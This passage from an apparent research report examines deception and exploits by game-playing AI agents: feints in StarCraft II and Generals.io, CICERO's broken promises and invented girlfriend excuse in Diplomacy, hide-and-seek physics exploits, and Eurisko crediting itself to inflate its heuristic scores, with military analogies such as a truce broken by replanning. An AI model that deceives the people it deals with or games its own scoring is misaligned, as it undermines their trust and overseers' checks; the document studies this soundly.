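The opinions of professional players do not resolve this. MaNa saw "a very human style of gameplay" in the early agents, while Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who advised DeepMind on the later version, thought its strategies were entirely its own. A better approach would be to compare the agent just after imitation with the agent at the end of the league. If the finished agent feinted more often, or in positions where people rarely do, the league would have added something beyond the replays. If the rate stayed the same, copying would be the simpler explanation.

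A battlefield optimizer that learns to feint from officers' examples in its training data will probably reproduce the officers' repertoire, which people can inspect in advance. One that learns to feint through reward could also find tactics that no one has recorded.

### Generals.io and an agent with no human examples

Generals.io is a much simpler strategy game, played in a web browser. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for the two-player version in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Each player has a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and wins by capturing the other's general. When armies meet, each side loses as many troops as the smaller army had. Players see only the cells they own and the cells touching them, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops.

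The agent started from random settings, had no human games to imitate, and played only against its current self. It received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the game ran past 2,048 turns, and no reward for intermediate achievements such as taking territory.

It did have two kinds of help in training: a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, and easier starting positions. In a full-size game the generals are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent almost never finds the enemy's by chance, so Straka and colleagues began with the generals two to six steps apart. They widened the gap in five stages, moving on each time the agent won at least 60% of its games against a player making random moves. The final training run took seven days on four processors.

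The agent then played on the game's public ladder for two months. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and finished first in all ten weekly standings. Against opponents rated 100 or more, the strongest group, it won about 70%. Its record against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, was 189 wins and 67 losses by 20 September 2026, and it led shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, 32 to 18.

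Speed is less of an advantage in Generals.io than it was for AlphaStar, because each side can make only one move per half-second turn. But the agent can use every turn without tiring, and its input includes an exact record of the enemy troops it last saw in each cell.

Straka and colleagues write that in Generals.io "deception emerges naturally", because a feint towards one flank can mask an attack on the other. They are describing what the game's rules make possible. They do not count the agent's feints or test whether its victories depend on them. The agent could be winning mainly by other means, such as good timing. All of a player's land produces new troops every 50 turns, so capturing territory just before then is unusually valuable.

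One of their experiments examines how the agent infers information its opponent is hiding. They found a component of the network whose activity tends to point to the enemy general. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, it pointed to the correct three-by-three block of cells on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This suggests that the agent is good at working out what an opponent is hiding, but does not show that it hides its own plans. Straka and colleagues also caution that they have not established what role the component plays in the agent's choices.

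If this agent does feint, it did not copy the feints from people. An earlier Generals.io program, zero v3, began by imitating expert games and plays on the same ladder. Counting the feints of both programs would show whether the human examples made a difference, a comparison that StarCraft II lacks.

StarCraft II, Generals.io and war all reward feints because the defender sees only part of the field and has to commit troops before knowing where the attack will come. The games otherwise look little like war, and their particular tactics would be useless to an army. In Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019), David Silver of DeepMind said that StarCraft's science-fiction elements kept AlphaStar too far from real fighting to have a direct military application, and that company policy ruled out helping to develop one. Generals.io is even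 more abstract than StarCraft.

### How to measure a feint

A test for feints cannot depend on what the agent intended, so it needs a definition that an observer can apply to a recorded game. One possible definition is that a feint occurs when a force moves towards a target within the opponent's sight, draws defenders to it, and does not press its attack, while the main attack arrives elsewhere.

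Feints are fairly easy to recognize in Generals.io because combat simply subtracts one side's troops from the other's. Suppose a general has 10 troops on its cell and a reserve of 40 nearby. The attacker has 30 troops approaching from the east through the fog and 8 in plain view to the west. If the reserve stays, the 30 attackers meet 50 defenders and lose. If the reserve marches west to meet the 8, the 30 attackers meet only 10 defenders and win with 20 left over. The western force could not have taken the general even if there were no reserve, so its value must lie in drawing the reserve away.

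The 8 might have been drawing the reserve away, scouting, or collecting territory. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change what the opponent sees or does and observe what happens to the western advance.

| Change | If the advance is a feint | If it is a real second attack |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent cannot see the western force | The advance loses its purpose and should become rarer | The advance becomes more attractive, since nobody will defend against it |
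| The opponent sees the western force but does not react | The force stops short or turns back | The force presses on |
| The opponent knows where the main attack will fall | The advance gains nothing | The advance may still pay |

The first change is the most informative, because a feint and a real attack should respond to it in opposite ways. It is also easy to get wrong, because a trained agent's observations won't show that an experimenter has blinded its opponent, so the agent may make the same moves anyway. The experimenter could instead compare positions where the ordinary rules already hide the western route with similar positions where the route runs past enemy cells. The experimenter could also train a new agent under rules that hide such movements, but for the full-size agent this would mean repeating a run of 672 processor-hours.

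The third change in the table has to reveal the attacker's plan as well as the position of its troops, so removing the fog would not be enough. The guard at the two gates could see the raider but still went to the wrong gate, because the guard did not know what the raider would do next. In Generals.io both sides move simultaneously, so a feint could work even on a fully visible board.

A separate measurement would show how much the feint helps. The only randomness in Generals.io is in the starting map, so a simulator can copy a game at the moment the western force appears and continue it many times. Suppose the eastern attack succeeds in 60 of 100 continuations when the opponent sees the western force, and in 45 of 100 when the simulator hides that force from the opponent but leaves the attacker's moves unchanged. Letting the opponent see the force would then raise the attack's success rate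 by 15 percentage points. If the two rates were equal, the feint would contribute nothing to winning.

Much of the necessary material is public. Straka and colleagues released their training code, the replays of all 1,147 games, and a simulator that runs at over 40 million turns a second on one processor. The simulator exactly reproduced all 10,000 recorded ranked games they checked it against.

The human opponent is the hardest part to reproduce. Once the simulator departs from the recorded game, nobody knows what Mithraaaa would have done next, so a program has to take over. If that program is a copy of the agent, it may have learned in self-play to ignore feints that deceive people. A program trained to imitate human players would react more realistically, but only to situations that resemble those in its training games. Experiments with live players would avoid this problem but would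 produce far fewer games.

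## Lying in Diplomacy: the CICERO agent

Players of poker, Stratego and StarCraft II mislead one another through their moves, and Diplomacy players can also do so in words. Seven players each command one of the great powers on a map of Europe on the eve of the First World War, and a player wins outright by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced CICERO, an agent that Meta built to play the full game, including the negotiations, against people.

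Each turn, players first negotiate in private, two at a time, and may write whatever they like. Then they all submit orders for their armies and fleets simultaneously. Equally strong forces that contest a region normally block each other, so a player who wants to advance usually needs support from someone else's units. The rules don't enforce agreements, so Germany can promise to support England and then attack it instead.

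Lying is therefore legal in Diplomacy, and it is common. Meta's researchers nevertheless tried to make CICERO honest, so a lie by CICERO, unlike a bluff in poker, would break a norm its designers wanted it to follow.

### How CICERO chose its moves

Self-play alone would not have produced a good Diplomacy player, because it can settle on habits that human allies do not share. One agent trained that way was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people. Meta therefore also used records of 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of them included conversations, which contained almost 13 million messages.

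CICERO's planner started from a network that had learned to predict what people do in a given position after a given conversation. Pure imitation of this kind is gullible. In one position, the network gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to no such thing, and the network switched to Belgium with 85% confidence. To correct for this, the planner assumed that each player balances human habit against self-interest by maximizing

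U = u − λD,

where u is the player's expected score, D measures how far the player's policy departs from the imitated one, and λ sets the cost of departing from it.

After predicting the other six players, the planner chose CICERO's own orders. It picked the orders with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × ln p,

where p is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. CICERO's own promises influenced its choice mainly through p. Suppose that, after promising peace, people keep the peace ten times as often as they attack. Keeping the promise then has an advantage of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. The players' scores in a game add up to 1, so an equal share for each of the seven is about 0.143. CICERO would break the promise if attacking raised its expected score by more than 0.007. Even if people kept such promises a hundred times as often as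 they broke them, the threshold would be only 0.014.

CICERO's estimates of expected score came from self-play without messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. Its reinforcement learning therefore never rewarded it for lying.

### How CICERO wrote its messages

A separate language model wrote the messages. It had learned to predict what human players would write, given the position, the conversations so far and an "intent", a list of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. During play, the planner supplied the intent, so the message to England would reflect the orders CICERO was planning at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues say this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty".

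To train this model, Meta had to label each human message with the orders it expressed. A player's actual orders would be the wrong label whenever the player had lied. The researchers therefore trained another network to infer the orders from the conversation, using a "truthful" subset of the data that excluded suspected lies. To create this subset, they estimated how likely the other player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns where this was most likely.

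Suppose a player writes "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacks Belgium. The labelling network, trained mostly on honest turns, labels the message with a plan to give support. The language model then learns to write that sentence when the plan is to give support, even though the player was lying. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained CICERO on a truthful subset of the data, but that restriction applied only to the labelling network, and the language model learned from messages of every kind.

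This method tied messages to plans only for the current turn. Intended orders for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so an offer of a lasting alliance had no strategic plan behind it. An intent was also a list of orders, so it could not express a conditional promise.

CICERO then filtered the messages in three main ways:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense. In live games, they rejected about half of the candidate messages.
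- A second filter rejected messages that made CICERO's intended orders look less likely. In a small test, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent.
- A third filter estimated how each message would change the recipient's moves, and could reject those that lowered CICERO's expected score. A message telling England where CICERO planned to attack might fail this test.

The third filter made CICERO less candid. CICERO could tell the truth about its orders whenever it mentioned them and still leave out what the recipient most needed to know.

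CICERO played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Players had five minutes for each negotiation. CICERO's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research, but Meta waited until the research was over to tell these players that they had faced an AI.

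### The broken promises and the false excuse

Park and colleagues examined the game records from Meta's experiment and concluded that CICERO was "an expert liar". In their most serious case, CICERO was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

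The transcript proves that CICERO made a plan with Germany and then gave England an assurance incompatible with it. The messages do not show which orders the planner had selected when CICERO wrote to England. In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany a joint attack on England.

In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia. When the player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. The exchange shows that CICERO broke the agreement, but it is poor evidence of why. The language model that wrote the answer received the planner's chosen orders but not the calculations behind them, so it could produce a plausible excuse whatever the planner's reason was.

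CICERO once gave a player a false excuse that had nothing to do with the game. After Meta's systems failed for ten minutes, the player asked where CICERO had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of its developers, posted the exchange on Twitter. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have increased the player's trust, but nothing in the exchange shows that it did, or that CICERO produced it for that purpose. Human players chat about their personal lives, and the language model was prone to inventing personal details about itself. Meta blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such inventions.

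### Premeditation, replanning or imitation

Park and colleagues call the North Sea case premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany.

The order of events rules out the simplest kind of change, in which CICERO made a sincere promise and only later found a reason to break it. But CICERO recomputed its intended orders every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn. The plan could have switched from attack to defence during the talks with England, and back during the talks with Germany. The promise to England was also conditional, so the language model may have written it without any matching plan.

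The technical set-up could cause smaller contradictions. A separate machine handled the conversation with each player, and it did not restart a message when news arrived from another player. Messages took only 10 to 30 seconds to generate, so this could explain one badly timed assurance but hardly sustained double-dealing. The language model also had information about Germany, because its input included CICERO's conversations with all six other players.

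A log of CICERO's intents would help to settle the matter. If the planner intended to attack the North Sea when CICERO promised to defend it, the message was false when sent. Even then, the falsehood might have been an error by the language model. In a test on 126 positions, experts judged about 7% of the model's unfiltered messages inconsistent with the plan.

The third filter could favour such errors when they were useful, producing something close to premeditation even though no component of CICERO represented lying. Suppose the language model writes eight candidate messages to England, and one of them wrongly promises safety. If England would respond by leaving a coast undefended, the false promise scores well and the more honest candidates score badly. When the choice of message made enough difference, CICERO discarded the three lowest-scoring candidates and chose at random among those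 that had passed its filters. The filter that checked messages against the intent might have caught the false promise, but it missed about a third of contradictions in testing.

Replanning is the more likely explanation for the broken pact with Russia. Suppose keeping a pact gives CICERO an expected score of 0.20 and attacking gives 0.19. CICERO promises peace, which matches its plan. Another player then offers to support the attack, which raises the expected score for attacking to 0.23. Attacking now gains 0.03, far more than the 0.007 that favours keeping the promise in the earlier example, so CICERO attacks.

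A promise can make betrayal more profitable, because an ally who believes it may move troops away from the border. The planner's predictions accounted for this kind of response but not for how a message would affect CICERO's relationship with that player over the rest of the game, so the victim's loss of trust had little chance to count against an attack. Once the plan had changed, the third filter also made CICERO less likely to warn the victim.

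CICERO kept some agreements that it could have broken. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, it offered England a truce. The planner withdrew CICERO's fleet as agreed when England accepted, but attacked when England gave a hostile answer.

Imitation of human chat best explains CICERO's mention of a girlfriend, and probably its excuse to Russia as well. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes Jonathan May, a researcher who later studied CICERO's play, as saying that its messages are "things a Diplomacy player has said before". But imitation cannot explain the attacks, because the planner chose them.

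Meta's researchers do not appear to have published a reply to Park and colleagues. Their claims about CICERO date from 2022. Their paper says they controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful", which may well be true of most of its messages. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further and said CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. That claim is defensible only if "intentionally" refers to CICERO's plan when it made the promise. The planner chose to attack Russia while the agreement was in place, and most players would call that a backstab.

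### Counting broken promises in 24 games

Park and colleagues chose their cases from the transcripts, so the cases cannot show how often CICERO misled people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure this in 24 new games, with more than 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four human players, recruited from Diplomacy forums, and copies of CICERO filled the remaining seats. Unlike the opponents in Meta's games, these players knew they were facing an AI. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

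To compare promises with moves, the researchers used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a format that reduces a sentence to a structure showing who does what to whom. They started with a program that converts English into AMR and trained it further on Diplomacy messages labelled by hand. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden, the program should extract that move from the message. The researchers then made two comparisons:

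1. A *broken commitment* occurs when a player promises a move, or agrees to one, and the move is missing from that player's final orders.
2. *Persuasion* occurs when a player's final orders include a move that another player suggested and that was not in the first player's original plan. Human players entered their plans before the talks began, and the researchers recorded CICERO's intents automatically.

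| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are both more deceptive and more persuasive than CICERO. Humans were clearly more persuasive, persuading one another about twice as often as CICERO persuaded them. The result on deception depends on whether broken commitments are counted per message or per seat, because CICERO sent about twice as many messages per seat as a human did. Counted per seat, the rates were almost the same, averaging 1.3 broken commitments per game for each copy of CICERO and 1.4 for each human.

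The detector was also unreliable. Experts checked about 4,800 messages and found 28 lies. The detector caught 20 of them but flagged 19 messages that the experts considered honest. It could not recognize a false promise of alliance, because such a promise names no move, and in at least one case it mistook a conditional promise for an unconditional one. CICERO's honesty training did not cover these kinds of promise either, so the study may have missed much of the deception that Park and colleagues describe.

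The players' own judgements were no better. They suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, but only 7.1% of messages from other humans. In messages between humans, players admitted to 45 lies and suspected 162, but only five of the suspicions were correct. Players also lied more to CICERO, marking 273 of their messages to it (about 5%) as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to one another.

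### Strategy as the source of the wins

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. That figure somewhat exaggerates its advantage, because copies of CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. The average number of supply centres held at the end of the game is better evidence. As Austria, CICERO averaged 7.9 and humans 1.0. As Turkey, CICERO averaged 6.9 and humans 1.1. They were almost level as Italy, which requires careful coordination of armies and fleets.

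To test whether talking helped, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games in which CICERO played only against itself. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, those three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages taken from old games. The best type of message added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

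The researchers conclude that CICERO wins through strategy rather than talk. Their evidence is good for games between copies of CICERO but less direct for games against people, because they had not yet tested a CICERO with restricted speech against human players. In Meta's data, talking appears to have some effect. CICERO's final orders in the league games included 2.6 successfully coordinated supporting moves per game, compared with 2.1 if it had kept the orders it planned before negotiating, and 3.5 for human players.

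These findings count against Park and colleagues' claim that repeated deception helped CICERO to its overwhelming victory in the North Sea game. Deception may have helped, but CICERO was also much better than most people at choosing moves, and one game is not enough to separate the two effects.

### What CICERO suggests about norms in weapons

CICERO is more relevant than the bluffing programs to a military system under orders to obey a norm. Meta tried to train it to be honest, but the game's rules did not enforce honesty and CICERO still broke promises. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that can negotiate binding contracts. An agent that keeps a contract it cannot break shows no more restraint than a Stratego program that never makes an illegal move. A weapon under the law of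 war is closer to CICERO's situation, because a commander can tell it to respect a truce but nothing physically stops it from firing.

CICERO failed because Meta applied the honesty measures to its messages and not to the planner, which chose moves to get a high score and gave the conversation very little weight. A battlefield optimizer could be divided in the same way. Suppose it announces a pause in firing so that the enemy can collect the wounded, and the announcement matches its plan. When enemy medics and soldiers come into the open, the expected value of firing rises and the planner changes its orders. A module that checks only whether each announcement matches the plan at the time would not detect a problem.

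The dispute over premeditation would matter in such a case because perfidy requires intent to betray. A system that planned the attack before announcing the pause looks much more like a perfidious soldier than one that replanned afterwards, although the medics would have legal protection either way. As the North Sea case shows, the messages alone may not be enough to tell the two apart, so investigators would also need a record of the system's plan at the time of each message.

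CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than people did, so it does not show that training for a norm is futile. Nobody tested a version without the honesty measures against people, so the reason for the lower rate is unknown. Meta also never made promise-keeping a firm constraint on CICERO's orders. It could have compared those orders with earlier promises before submitting them, much as Wongkamjan and colleagues later did. With their detector, such a check would have stopped almost as many honest moves as dishonest ones and missed more than a quarter of the lies.

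## Exploits in hide-and-seek and in a naval wargame

Agents can also win without deceiving their opponents, by exploiting the physics or rules of a game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), researchers at the AI company OpenAI describe agents that learned to use boxes and ramps much as people would, and then found tricks that only their simulated world made possible.

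### How the hiders and seekers learned

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders earn 1 if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 otherwise. The seekers' reward is the reverse.

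Agents can move, grab an object in front of them, and lock an object in place so that only their own team can unlock it. They earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp. They learned by self-play, and their strategies appeared in this order:

| Strategy | Team | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes and locking them in place | Hiders | About 25 million |
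| Moving a ramp to the fort and jumping in | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before building | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding to the fort on top of a box ("box surfing") | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later, with no count given |

The counts are approximate. Elsewhere, Baker and colleagues report that hiders in their standard set-up learned to lock the ramps away after 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training.

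After hiders built forts, seekers began climbing ramps to get into them, and hiders responded by locking the ramps away. These strategies are ordinary tool use, which people could copy with real boxes and ramps. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's team had predicted the forts. Baker and colleagues expected ramp locking to be the last stage, so box surfing surprised them.

The evidence is stronger than an anecdote from one match because the researchers ran the training three times from different random starts, and recorded how far agents moved each kind of object and how many objects they locked. Box movement and locking rose sharply when hiders began to build forts. Box surfing shows up less clearly, as a slight increase in box movement after the seekers are released. The researchers do not report how often seekers surfed.

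The later strategies also depended on the training conditions. When the researchers removed the walls, only two or four of the six stages appeared. Agents that trained on much smaller batches of experience never learned to lock the ramps away.

### Tricks with boxes, ramps and the edge of the arena

Box surfing works because agents in the simulator move by applying a force to their own bodies, whether or not they are touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it therefore drags the box along as it moves. A real person who tried this would push the box backward with their feet as hard as they pulled it forward with their hands, so the box would stay where it was. Seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the fort.

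Baker and colleagues left this flaw in place and let the hiders respond. The hiders could stop the trick by locking every box, but their average reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking them all.

According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings, in rare cases a hider would take a box, leave the arena and keep running endlessly. The hider didn't need an error in the physics to do this, because nothing stopped it from leaving and the reward didn't discourage it. The researchers responded by adding a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

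Packt Hub also describes two tricks with ramps. Seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and hiders removed ramps from the play area by abusing the simulator's contact physics. Simulators calculate contact only approximately. When two solid objects overlap slightly at the end of a time step, the program pushes them apart, and if it handles the overlap badly, it can throw one of them into the air. Such an error probably explains the seekers' launches too. Baker and colleagues offer no specific fix for the ramp exploits but call for research into building environments without such behaviour. OpenAI's own account, *Emergent tool use*, warns that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

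Box surfing deceives nobody, though writers often mention it alongside deceptive AI. Unlike a feint, it still works on a hider who knows exactly what the seeker will do next.

The timing of box surfing matters more for military testing. The flaw behind it was in the simulator from the first game, but the seekers could enter the forts more easily by ramp until the hiders locked the ramps away. After that, the seekers still needed roughly another 270 million games to find the trick. A tester who stopped at 300 million games would not have seen it. An exploit can therefore remain undiscovered until an opponent's defence blocks the easier methods, and opponents change their defences in war.

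### Trapping the opponent before the game begins

One striking tactic did not depend on a flaw in the physics. In a variant of the game, seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. The seekers again began frozen, this time for half of the 200 steps. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes.

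The designers had frozen the seekers to give the hiders a head start. The hiders broke no rule by moving the frozen seekers.

Restricting the hiders did not remove the tactic. In the basic version of this variant, hiders lost reward for going near the walls after the preparation phase. When the researchers applied that penalty throughout the game, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box. They needed about twice as much training to discover this method, but the seekers still ended up in the corner. Penalizing only one method may lead an optimizer to another with the same result.

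### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleets

An older case comes from Traveller, a science-fiction tabletop wargame published by GDW. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, players designed fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget and fought them against each other. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won in 1981 and 1982 with fleets he designed using a program called Eurisko.

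Lenat's *EURISKO* presents Eurisko as a program that learns new heuristics, or rules of thumb, and new concepts. It did not learn by adjusting a neural network. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer With a Mind of Its Own* describes how the program applied its heuristics and concepts to Traveller. Eurisko designed ships, simulated a battle, analysed the result, adjusted the fleet and fought again. After a number of battles it found, for example, that ships could easily carry enough armour to resist energy guns.

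The winning fleet of 1981 had 96 ships, according to the list in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*. Of these, 75 were identical missile ships built into armoured planetoids, each costing about 13 billion credits. Those 75 would have used about 98% of a trillion-credit budget. The list suggests a slower fleet than the swarm of small, nimble craft that popular retellings sometimes describe. The other contestants laughed at the fleet and then lost to it, according to a passage by the engineer K. Eric Drexler in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*. Drexler quotes Lenat as saying that nobody connected with the program had played the game or even seen it played before the tournament.

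The rules changed before the 1982 tournament. According to Lenat, in an article excerpt that a player reposted under *Rules and Game Conventions*, success now depended partly on a fleet's agility, which a damaged ship reduced. Lenat said Eurisko's solution was that any damaged ship "would sink itself", which raised the fleet's agility again. Suppose a fleet is only as agile as its least agile ship. If nine ships have an agility of 6 and damage reduces a tenth to 1, the whole fleet drops to 1. Destroying the damaged ship leaves nine ships and brings the fleet's agility back to 6.

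*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) proposed changes for tournaments that Housman helped to run. He complained that missiles cost and weighed nothing, so a turret could reload forever, that some ships had become statistically impossible to hit, and that some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. He proposed magazines that could run out, a small chance of hitting any ship, and letting players abandon damaged ships, which would then no longer count towards victory. If the organizers adopted that last proposal, discarding a damaged ship in 1982 was closer to using a new rule than to finding a loophole.

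Housman says only that the changes had been tried in consolation rounds and would enter regular play if officially adopted. Pete, a Traveller player who has tried to reconstruct the tournaments, found conflicting accounts of whether special rules applied, and guesses that they probably did in 1982 but not in 1981.

Housman's draft, which does not mention Eurisko, suggests that people were exploiting the rules too. He writes that "rocks" had won the first year's tournaments instead of the elegant warships many people expected, that designers bought single batteries of weapons only to benefit from a generous damage rule, and that many players used robot pilots to get around the limit on pilots. Eurisko's rivals may therefore have been looking for weak rules as well, but been worse at finding them.

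Lenat contributed heavily to the victory and reportedly took about 60% of the credit for it. He had never played the game, but he could still judge which of Eurisko's ideas deserved more attention. Because the fleets came from a person and a search program working together, they are weaker evidence than hide-and-seek about what optimization finds by itself. There is no record of what Eurisko would have designed without Lenat's guidance.

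Lenat also reported that Eurisko once exploited his scoring system. The program rated its heuristics by their usefulness, and one heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new idea appeared. Because Eurisko could change its own code, Lenat eventually prevented it from changing part of that code.

### DARPA's search for unfair advantages

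Lenat's program found weak rules while trying to win. In 2020 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, began paying teams to look for imbalances in games on purpose. Its call for proposals, *Gamebreaker*, defined a balanced game as one in which equally skilled players each win about half the time. DARPA wanted methods that could measure balance, identify what it depends on, and find the new capabilities, tactics or rule changes that would upset it most.

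Game companies want balance because it makes games more entertaining, but a military wants an advantage. DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) reports that the programme manager, Dan Javorsek, hoped to apply the methods to simulated wargames in which soldiers train for real battle. DARPA chose nine teams to each develop a method on one game and test it on a second. Each team could receive up to a million dollars over 18 months.

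Northrop Grumman, a US arms manufacturer, chose a game much closer to war than StarCraft II. Command: Modern Operations simulates combat across a whole region with units based on real weapons and sensors, and its users can replace public figures for missile speed or sensor range with more accurate ones. In Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* (2020), Joshua Bernstein of Northrop Grumman describes the goal as finding "broken states", in which one player can gain an unexpected advantage. The agents had to stay within the game's rules. Bernstein also wanted to explore the implicit assumptions developers made when designing a weapon, so the search covered false assumptions about real weapons as well as about the game.

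DARPA anticipated that a search might produce nonsense. Each team had to predict the effects of changes that the government had chosen independently, partly "to avoid trivial or absurd solutions". But this safeguard would not screen out a tactic that is sensible but unlawful.

The published results are modest. Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues (2021), in *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning*, studied a small StarCraft II battle between two kinds of unit, Marines and Roaches. They varied each side's health and attack strength by up to 50%, simulated 6,010 battles, and trained a model to predict how a battle would develop. They then looked for settings that minimized

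J = Σ (s₁ − s₂)²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of their original health that the two sides still have, and the sum runs over steps 15 to 20 of the battle. A low J means that both sides are losing health at about the same rate. In one example, the Marines won all ten battles before the adjustment, in about 15 steps each. Afterwards they won two of ten, and the battles lasted about 65 steps. The split was uneven because the same starting position always produces the same winner, and eight of the ten positions slightly favoured the Roaches.

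The same pre-trained agents fought every battle, so the researchers were varying unit strength rather than looking for new tactics. Their model could in principle also find settings that make a game less balanced, but they used it only to make the game fairer.

A team at Purdue University did similar work. DeLaurentis (2020) asked which sequence of actions would unbalance an even contest, and presented the project as preparation for "Mosaic warfare", in which many separate systems share the work of finding and attacking targets. In the published study, *Toward Automated Game Balance* (DeLaurentis, Panchal and colleagues, 2021), the team also restored balance. Bots played a simple strategy game called microRTS against each other, a model predicted the winner, and the team adjusted the settings that contributed most to an unfair result.

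Gamebreaker is good evidence that the US military is interested in automated searches for unfair advantages. But Northrop Grumman does not seem to have published what its agents found in Command, so the program provides little evidence of what such searches find.

### Which exploits would work outside the game

Defense Daily quotes Susan Wilson, a laboratory director at Northrop Grumman, as saying that using AI "to exploit engagement models" could help improve military strategy. Engagement models are simulations of combat, and whether an exploit that works in one would also defeat a real enemy depends on what the exploit relies on.

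| Exploit | What it relies on | Outside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | An agent can push itself along without touching the ground | Fails |
| Launching off ramps | Probably an error in simulated contact | Fails |
| Firing missiles forever | The rules give missiles no weight and no limit | Fails when the magazines are empty |
| Running out of the arena | Nothing forbids or penalizes leaving | Works |
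| Trapping frozen seekers | Nothing protects a player who cannot move | Works against anyone who really cannot move |
| Sinking damaged ships | Agility matters more than the ship | Can work, if the commander accepts the losses |

The endless missiles come from a rulebook, but they are a simulator flaw because the rule describes how the world works, and a real ship would run out. Sinking damaged ships exploits a constraint that real fleets also face, since a fleet that stays together can move no faster than its slowest ship. A real commander could gain speed by abandoning that ship, but would normally refuse because of the crew and the ship's value, which a score based on agility leaves out.

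Some exploits combine flaws in the simulator's physics with flaws in the objective or rules. The head-on attacks that dogfighting agents learned in simulation may be an example. One way to separate the two is to correct the physics, leave the objective and rules unchanged, and retrain the agent. If the tactic disappears, it probably depended on the simulator; otherwise, the objective or the rules need to be examined.

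A military system can exploit a badly drawn rule on the battlefield as well as in the simulator, because the same rule applies in both. Suppose commanders forbid strikes within 200 metres of a hospital, and the software checks only the distance between the aim point and the hospital. An optimizer could choose an aim point 201 metres away and a weapon whose blast reaches 300 metres. Improving the simulator's flight physics would not prevent this, because the blast would behave the same way in reality.

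When Baker and colleagues retrained hide-and-seek agents to build a shelter around a fixed object, those agents learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though building forts had been their main defence. Learned skills can be closely tied to the task that produced them. But an exploit can recur without carrying over from one setting to another, because each new agent that trains under the weak rule can discover it again.

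Field trials are also better at catching simulator flaws than rule flaws. A robot that tried to surf on a real box would not move, and its engineers would notice at once. The strike at 201 metres would destroy its target and pass the software's distance check, so a trial that recorded only those two results would count it as a success.

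## Simulated dogfights and the flight trials that followed

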